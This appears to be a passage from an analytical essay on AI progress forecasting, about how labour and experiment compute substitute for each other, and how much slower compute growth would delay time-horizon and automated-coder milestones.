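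The answers are weaker evidence than they look, because the questions are not comparable. In the question about researchers, there are half as many throughout the decade, but their number still grows at the usual rate. In the question about hardware, costs fall roughly half as fast on a logarithmic scale, which compounds into a much larger change over ten years. Respondents who believe that researchers and hardware matter equally could therefore still give a much larger figure for hardware.

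In the research equation, with a return of 1 and efficiency tripling every year, halving the number of researchers would have left efficiency half as high at the end of the decade. That is a loss of less than eight months of progress out of ten years, or about 6%. A 25% loss would require a return of about 4. Some respondents may believe that research effort is that productive, but the survey did not specify how to measure progress, and few people think of progress in logarithms.

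Many respondents probably misunderstood the questions, as Grace and colleagues also suspected. For every input, far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. For researchers, 100% would mean that half as many of them would have achieved nothing in a decade, and 0% would mean that half of the field had made no difference.

### Effort, compute and progress all rose together

The survey had to use an imaginary decade because the inputs to AI research all grew together in the real one, so the data can't show which of them caused the progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Companies were also hiring quickly.

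Suppose research effort, training compute and efficiency have all tripled every year. Research effort may have produced the whole efficiency gain, with a return of 1. It may instead have had a return of 0.5, with larger training runs producing the rest, or larger training runs may have produced the whole gain. All three explanations fit the past perfectly. Their forecasts differ only when one input slows and the other doesn't, which is the case a conditional forecast is supposed to cover.

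Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to avoid the problem by estimating the importance of compute from US industry statistics. American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they create on pay, which leaves about 20% for equipment. If managers divide their budgets sensibly, a 1% rise in computing power should raise output by about 0.2%. Computing power has doubled roughly every two years and the number of AI papers and patents every ten, which fits that figure.

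However, performance on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. One possible reason is that Douglas and Verstyuk measured computing power across the whole American economy and assumed that AI's share of it stayed constant. But the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% to 18% of US investment in computer equipment between 2010 and 2022. They also acknowledge that their sample is small, because it covers only a few decades and each year's figures are very similar to the last.

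### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments can separate the causes of progress where historical data cannot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much individual innovations contributed to the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that language models got from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They took a small, modern language model, replaced each innovation in turn with what researchers had used before it, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same performance.

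Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations they tested reduced training compute by less than half. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, an older type of neural network used for text. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold improvement, so the innovations overlapped. Even after adding estimates for innovations they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

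Gundlach and colleagues found much of the remaining gain when they trained models of different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a bigger advantage over the LSTM as compute increased. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer. A better way of dividing compute between larger models and more data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could account for.

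Researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but it could have produced a steady gain in measured efficiency for years afterwards, because its advantage grew with model size and companies kept training larger models. Some of the threefold yearly trend that forecasters attribute to research effort may therefore be a delayed result of buying chips. If so, the ratio of growth rates overstates the true return to effort.

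Measured efficiency also depends on the model used as the baseline. If the baseline is an LSTM, efficiency grows every year that compute does, but this advantage disappears if the baseline is a transformer, because both models have it.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, far fewer than today's models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier attributed only about 20% of the gains over nine years to the transformer, though it acknowledged that this could be too low if the transformer had also made it easier to use more compute. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more secure than the estimate of how large it was in 2023.

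Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding and use an extreme example to show what it could mean. In the usual model, capability depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If both stand at 100, a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises effective compute from 10,000 to 100,000. In the extreme example, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them, so the same tenfold improvement would achieve nothing until the company had more chips.

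A forecaster who lowers compute growth but keeps the efficiency trend at threefold a year assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on scale. If they do, slower compute growth also slows efficiency gains, so effective compute grows more slowly than forecast and the predicted dates are too early.

Past progress may overstate this dependence. While companies were buying more chips every year, the valuable discoveries were the ones that worked best on large training runs, so researchers had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought is less hopeful about progress with a fixed supply of chips, because each past increase in scale brought a new set of easy improvements that researchers would no longer get.

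## Can more researchers or AI workers make up for missing compute?

Suppose an AI company plans to have 100,000 chips for experiments in 2029 but can only get 50,000. Its research might barely slow down if extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for the missing chips by designing each experiment more carefully, running smaller ones, or working out in advance which ideas will fail. But if the company already has more good ideas than it has chips to test, extra researchers would only add more untested ideas.

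If labour and compute are substitutes, a company can largely make up for a shortage of one by buying enough of the other, and a forecast can state a single condition on total research effort. If they are complements, the scarcer input limits how fast research goes, so the forecast needs a separate condition for each. A forecast that assumed only a certain total budget would be too early if the company hired enough researchers but couldn't get enough chips.

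### A ceiling on what labour can do

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Models often combine the inputs with a constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that σ is the same whatever mix of inputs a company has:

R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all as multiples of today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts compared with labour, and ρ sets how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ puts σ below 1 and means that compute and labour are complements.

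Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83) and compute fixed at today's level. The formula becomes

R = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With a thousand times as much labour, L^(−0.2) is about 0.25, the bracket is about 0.63, and effort rises roughly tenfold. Adding still more labour shrinks L^(−0.2) towards zero, but the 0.5 from compute does not change, so effort approaches a limit of 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's level.

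The table gives research effort for other values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Labour | ρ = 0.5 (σ = 2) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The same formula gives the labour needed to make up for a compute shortage. A company with half the compute it expected would need between 1.7 and 2.6 times as much labour in all four cases, so the value of ρ matters little for a shortage of this size. With a tenth of the compute, it would need about 3 times the labour if ρ is 0.5, 10 times if ρ is 0, and 81 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour would be enough.

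Forethought treats the factor of 32 as a limit on the pace of progress, which assumes that doubling the effort doubles the pace. With GATE's λ of 0.4, 32 times the effort would make progress only four times as fast.

### Borrowing estimates from the rest of the economy

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, research effort could rise to at most about six times today's level. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of the related parameter ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times today's level.

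Forethought doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could change it a thousandfold or more. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI workers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips.

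A sceptic can reply that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that this number doesn't rise because the largest runs grow too. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments must have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against large experiments being indispensable. It is weaker against a mild bottleneck, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers may have hidden the effect. Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would hold research back only after labour had grown enormously.

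### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. They used 27 observations, each of one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper compared with researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher. The size of the shift reveals σ:

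ln(compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With a σ of 1, the company doubles its compute per researcher and splits its budget between wages and compute as before. With a σ of 0, it keeps compute per researcher the same, because extra chips are useless without extra people.

In the first version of the analysis, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The price of compute had fallen sharply relative to wages, and companies had shifted their spending heavily towards compute.

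The second version allows for the growth of AI models. An experiment that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to be informative about the models of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The price of one of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when they can't do without something. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

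The first version uses better data. But adding training compute to the equation lowered σ from 2.58 to roughly zero, and σ should have stayed about the same if raw compute were the right measure.

Both versions have a serious weakness because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report that gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the estimates, which depend only on changes over time. But if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

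The first estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would make labour and compute mild complements. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and considered it still unclear whether researchers need more experiment compute as training runs grow.

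### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine a sudden abundance of labour. In the scenario, 30 AI copies replace each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate.

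Most of the five people, who all work in the same industry, said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. The five thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. With equal weights and a pace proportional to effort, a twofold gain implies a ρ of about −1 and a 20-fold gain implies a ρ of about −0.07, which is almost as wide a range as the one among economists.

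Much of their disagreement was about small experiments. One researcher thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up experimental work tenfold, while another put the gain at 5%. Some techniques work only on large models, which limits what researchers can learn from small ones. The interviews are weak evidence for any specific estimate because they took place in March 2024 and Forethought found the participants through its own contacts.

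CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, got a different result in an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry. More of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by compute, and more would have spent extra funding on talent. But the heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it, and researchers at leading AI companies are presumably more like them than like the average respondent. The two results are compatible even if labour and compute are complements, because a university group can be limited by a shortage of skilled people even though a company with 900 times its present staff would be limited by a shortage of chips.

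The AI Futures Project used interviews and surveys to set the corresponding numbers in its own model. It assumes that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while 100 times as much coding labour only doubles it. On those figures, a company with half the experiment compute would need about six times the coding labour to keep up, and one with a tenth of the compute would need about 440 times. The model's actual requirement is probably higher, because the figures describe changes from today's mix of compute and labour, and the benefit of extra coders fades as their number grows, up to a maximum 15-fold increase in research effort.

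Coding is only part of research, though. Forethought mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, better judgement could make up for far more missing compute than extra coders could.

### AI workers need chips too

The interviewers gave their imaginary company enough additional compute to run all the AI copies. A real company has to find it. The number of AI workers it can run is

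AI workers = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ effective compute per worker

so a general shortage of chips also causes a shortage of AI labour. If AI does all the research and the company has half the expected chips for every purpose, then both inputs halve and research effort halves with them, whatever the value of σ. AI workers can make up for missing experiment compute only if the company still has chips to run them on, or if better algorithms let it run more of them on the chips it has.

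Companies may also raise both inputs together. Tadepalli (2026) suspects Anthropic has done this, and in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* estimates the effect with a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic added experiment compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. The formula assumes a σ of exactly 1, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption.

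*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. That might be because AI labour can replace compute, or because Anthropic is buying enough compute to keep up with its AI labour. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

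### TasteVal and the stretching of compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting the training data for a small language model. The system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two of whom attempted each task under the same conditions. The best expert attempt at each task serves as the standard.

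Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, measured by the compute needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Good judgement can therefore make up for some missing compute, at least on tasks like these, but this does not make labour and compute substitutes in the economist's sense. In the production function, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently is the same as having 2.3 times as much of it. If ρ is −0.2, that raises the ceiling from 32 times today's effort to 74 times. Adding more AI workers of the same quality would not raise it further unless their judgement continued to improve.

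A smaller test in the same paper is closer to a direct test of substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, which uses more inference compute in the hope of saving experiment compute. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold, for 53% more total cost, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a naive guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the limit set by random variation.

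The 2.3 also measures only the time saved on the same hardware. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, and Opus 5.5 reached the expert's score in less than half the time. This doesn't show that it could have matched the expert with less than half the hardware, because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments at once and learns less from each round.

Every task came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The AI systems also worked on problems that someone else had chosen. *rTaste* (2026) found that AI agents were worse at judging experiments they had proposed themselves. It also cites an assessment of four leading AI companies, none of which appeared to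 let agents decide what to research or how to divide the budget.

If the trend carries over to frontier research, it would change forecasts substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of improvement into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose good problems improves as fast as the ability to choose good experiments, an assumption they did not test.

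### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomised amounts of labour and experiment compute. One team might get extra people, another extra chips, a third both, and a fourth neither. Random assignment would address the main problem with the historical data, which is that companies chose both inputs for reasons outsiders can't see. Because the experiment would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

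Doubling labour is probably too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 46% if it is 0.5. A company would need a huge number of teams to detect that difference, and managers could hardly guess it. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 3.9-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 30-fold if it is 0.5. A company could give a team 100 times as many AI workers, but not 100 times as many people, so the version with AI labour may be the most informative as well as the more affordable.

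METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR randomised which model people used but not how much compute they had, so the result measures how much human time a better model saves, not whether it saves compute.

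Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials of their own. A trial that lasts a few weeks could make compute look more essential than it is, because people often need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Charles Jones has suggested that this is why economists find that inputs substitute for each other more easily over long periods than over short ones. The teams would also have to test some of their ideas on large models. If every task fitted on one chip, the trial could not show whether small experiments can replace large ones, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

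## How far do forecast dates move if compute growth slows?

Slower compute growth would barely delay AI companies if they could easily replace missing chips with extra labour, but progress should slow in step with compute if they can't replace chips at all. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much later AI would reach a given time horizon in the second case.

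Whitfill and colleagues assume that an AI system's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency follows the research equation with experiment compute as the only input, so extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. From the assumption about effective compute they get

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

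where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

The assumption about experiment compute lets them replace the last term. Once experiment compute has grown steadily for some time, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast, where r is the return to research. If a company also divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

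growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ stayed constant, because a falling γ would have slowed the time horizon's growth even while compute grew steadily. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

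This result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms improve only because of experiment compute. If they instead improved at the same pace regardless of chip supply, training compute would account for about half of the growth in time horizons, assuming a return of 0.95, a figure Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth in time horizons by only about a quarter. The steady trends of the past are consistent with both assumptions.

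### A check on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available language models, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons across 30 data points, which covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The team also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

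The line levelled off for the largest models. This may be because the developers of Llama 3.1 trained every size of model on the same text, which left the largest with too little data to make full use of its compute. After adjusting for this, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation. A line that bends downwards still fitted slightly better, at 97%, so γ may fall as compute grows.

The test is reasonable evidence about training compute, though it involved only two families. It provides no evidence on whether a company's algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer chips for experiments, and half of the predicted slowdown depends on that.

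The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to the usual estimate of 3. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

### Why harder milestones slip more

To work out the size of a delay by hand, suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and the milestone is tasks that take about six months of full-time work, ten doublings away. If task length doubles every seven months, AI reaches the milestone in 70 months, or about 5.8 years.

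Now suppose compute growth halves after two years. The time horizon doubles about 3.4 times in those two years, which leaves 6.6 doublings at 14 months each. They take another 92 months, so AI reaches the milestone after about 9.7 years, a delay of 3.8 years. In general,

delay = (D − s) × (1/f − 1)

where D is when the milestone would have arrived without the slowdown, s is when the slowdown starts, and f is the fraction of the old growth rate that remains. In the example, (5.8 − 2) × (2 − 1) = 3.8.

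A milestone three doublings away would arrive before the slowdown and so would not be delayed. One twelve doublings away would take seven years without the slowdown and five years longer with it. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they require happen at the slower pace.

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that time horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as at 50%. That gap is about 2.3 doublings, so without a slowdown AI would do the six-month tasks with 80% reliability about 16 months after doing them with 50%. The delay caused by the slowdown grows from 3.8 years at 50% reliability to 5.2 years at 80%.

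Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's plans. They estimated the company's past compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

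| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend continuing |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

These delays roughly match the formula if the time horizon grows about a third as fast after the slowdown as before it. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. When they allowed γ to fall as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven, because each doubling of the time horizon then needs more compute than the last. If γ is falling, the delays in the table are too short.

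Another simplification makes them too long. In the model, algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does, whereas under the research equation it takes time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues think this makes little difference because half of the adjustment takes only months. The time for half of it is

ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of experiment compute)

If λ is 1 and experiment compute triples every year, that period is between seven and eight months. If λ is 0.4, as in GATE, it is 19 months, rising to more than three years once compute growth has halved. With a return of 1, including the adjustment in the hand calculation reduces the 9.7 years to about 9.1 if λ is 1 and about 8.5 if λ is 0.4.

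### What happens when labour counts

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to the model. They gave labour two thirds of the weight in research effort and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, despite labour's larger weight, because staff numbers grow slowly.

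AI labour could grow much faster. If human and AI labour together grew tenfold a year, the same equation would give a slowdown of only about a quarter. But a company would need chips to run those AI workers, so it might not be able to sustain that growth while compute growth slowed.

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. In their equations, better AI cannot speed up research, so progress can never outpace compute. They acknowledge this and expect the model to hold only until such an acceleration begins.

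The model's assumption that labour can be left out may already be starting to fail. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's recent progress has been twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If most of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR thinks, labour matters too much to leave out. The assumption is easier to defend if Tadepalli is right that much of the acceleration comes from extra experiment compute.

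### The forecast against newer measurements

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues extended. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the old trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster progress and guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

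The actual figure is close to 40. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's November update found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months.

Going from a week to a month takes about two more doublings. AI would get there around the middle of 2027 at the recent pace, or around the start of 2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Both dates are earlier than the 2029 that Whitfill and colleagues expected without a slowdown. They also come before compute growth slows on OpenAI's projected path, so the 2033 forecast for one-month tasks is probably about five years too late. If 80% time horizons are still a fifth as long, AI would reach one-month tasks at that reliability in early 2028 at the recent pace. The slowdown would barely affect that date either,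 though it would still delay later milestones.

The measurements are uncertain, but probably not by enough to make the 2033 date plausible. For most of the new tasks, METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing people doing them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

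The faster pace also casts doubt on the assumed proportionality between compute and the time horizon. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at about the same rate, roughly 3.3-fold a year. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, so on this model OpenAI's R&D compute should now be growing about tenfold a year too. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing only about 3.3-fold a year. One company can increase its share of that stock for a while, but it could hardly triple its share every year.

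Something besides compute growth, perhaps AI labour or better training methods, has therefore probably made the time horizon grow faster. The easy stretch that Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks might explain some of the faster growth after 2023, but the best models' time horizons are now far longer than 30 minutes.

A forecaster could reasonably choose a milestone based on everyday work instead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks their staff give to AI. The 80% time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

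A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Even if AI's time horizons on everyday work and on METR's tasks both doubled every seven months, everyday work would reach any given horizon almost three years later. Halving compute growth in the meantime would add almost three more years to the delay. A forecast for AI that can do month-long projects inside a real company is therefore much more sensitive to compute growth than a forecast for month-long benchmark tasks.

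### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

The AI Futures Model can simulate a more drastic case, in which a company's training and experiment compute stop growing altogether while its human and AI labour keep growing.

With Kokotajlo's settings from around the start of 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing as scheduled. If growth stops at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, a delay of about nine years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, a delay of about one year.

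Much of the difference arises because the Automated Coder was further away in the model at the start of 2027 (more than three years) than at the start of 2029 (about 1.2 years). Distance alone would make the 2027 delay less than three times as long as the 2029 delay, but it is about nine times as long. The rest comes from the way progress fades after compute stops growing.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so effective compute has grown ninefold a year. A milestone 1.2 years away then needs 14 times today's effective compute, and one 3.2 years away needs about 1,100 times. If the supply of chips is frozen, better algorithms have to provide all of that increase. If research effort is frozen too, and λ and β are both 0.4, the research equation implies that the 14-fold gain takes about four years and the 1,100-fold gain about 36. The further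 milestone is delayed much more because researchers have to keep searching long after the easy improvements have run out.

Both delays are much shorter in the AI Futures Model because labour continues to contribute. A rough calculation reproduces the 2039 date. Experiment compute currently grows about threefold a year and human labour about twofold. In the model, both slow by 2030, compute to about twofold and labour to about 1.5-fold. A tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, so compute adds 30% to 55% to research effort each year, while human labour adds 10% to 20%. Experiment compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

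If that 70% disappears, algorithmic progress gradually falls to about 30% of its usual pace, averaging about half the usual pace over the first 12 years. Algorithmic progress normally provides roughly half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute, which provides the rest, stops contributing at once. Effective compute therefore grows at about a quarter of its usual pace over those 12 years, so progress that would have taken a little over three years takes about 12.

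This calculation ignores automation, which could make the date earlier or later. AI coders add labour, but as their number grows, so does the shortage of experiments for them to work on.

A stop in compute growth also lengthens the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. In the model, that time is normally 1.33 years, but it rises to four years if compute stops growing in 2029 and to more than five if it stops in 2027. So although the 2029 stop has little effect on when the Automated Coder arrives, it roughly triples the time from then to superintelligence.

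The nine-year delay assumes a baseline of 2030, which is now out of date because Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027 by the August update. With that median, a stop at the start of 2027 would come ten months before the Automated Coder. This resembles the 2029 stop in the older run and suggests a delay of about a year. With Lifland's date of January 2030, the same stop would come three years before the Automated Coder and could still delay it by many years.

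### A tenfold cut in research compute

A company could also lose chips it already has. A tenfold cut in R&D compute would make AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8, according to a 2026 estimate that used a modified version of the AI Futures Model. The cut applies equally to experiments, training runs and the AI workers doing research.

The estimate assumes that inputs stay fixed after the cut, so the baseline is a company whose compute and labour are also fixed, at today's levels. If two milestones would be two years apart for that company, they would be about 12 years apart after a tenfold cut, which is a sixfold slowdown. The slowdown would be greater relative to a company that was still buying chips.

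The model needed changing because the usual formula for effective compute is misleading when compute is cut. The AI Futures Model, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE all multiply the training compute a company has used so far by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This works reasonably well while compute is growing fast, because most of the total is recent. After a large cut, the company will have used most of the total with older algorithms.

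Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute and would normally use another 100 next year. Its algorithms become three times as efficient over that year, averaging about twice today's efficiency. A cut in compute reduces next year's training to 10 units. To keep the example simple, the cut does not affect algorithmic progress.

| Method | Effective compute after a normal year | After a year with the cut | Pace of progress after the cut |
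|---|---|---|---|
| All past compute × latest algorithms | 200 × 3 = 600 | 110 × 3 = 330 | About two thirds of normal |
| New compute × algorithms in use at the time | 100 + (100 × 2) = 300 | 100 + (10 × 2) = 120 | About a sixth of normal |

The usual method understates the effect of the cut because it treats the old 100 units as if the company had repeated all its past training with the new algorithms. The company would have to use more compute to benefit from those algorithms, and it has only a tenth as much available as before. Applying the cut to the 100 units already used would overstate the effect, because effective compute would drop to 10 overnight, as though the company had deleted its best model.

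After the initial drop, progress partly recovers. As algorithms improve, each remaining chip adds more effective compute, until effective compute grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. The long-run slowdown is then

slowdown = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

Here m is how much the loss of experiments directly slows algorithmic progress, and β, as in the research equation, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The slowdown rises from m when β is zero to the full factor of ten when β is very large, because a company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability and so has used up more of the easy ideas by the time it gets there.

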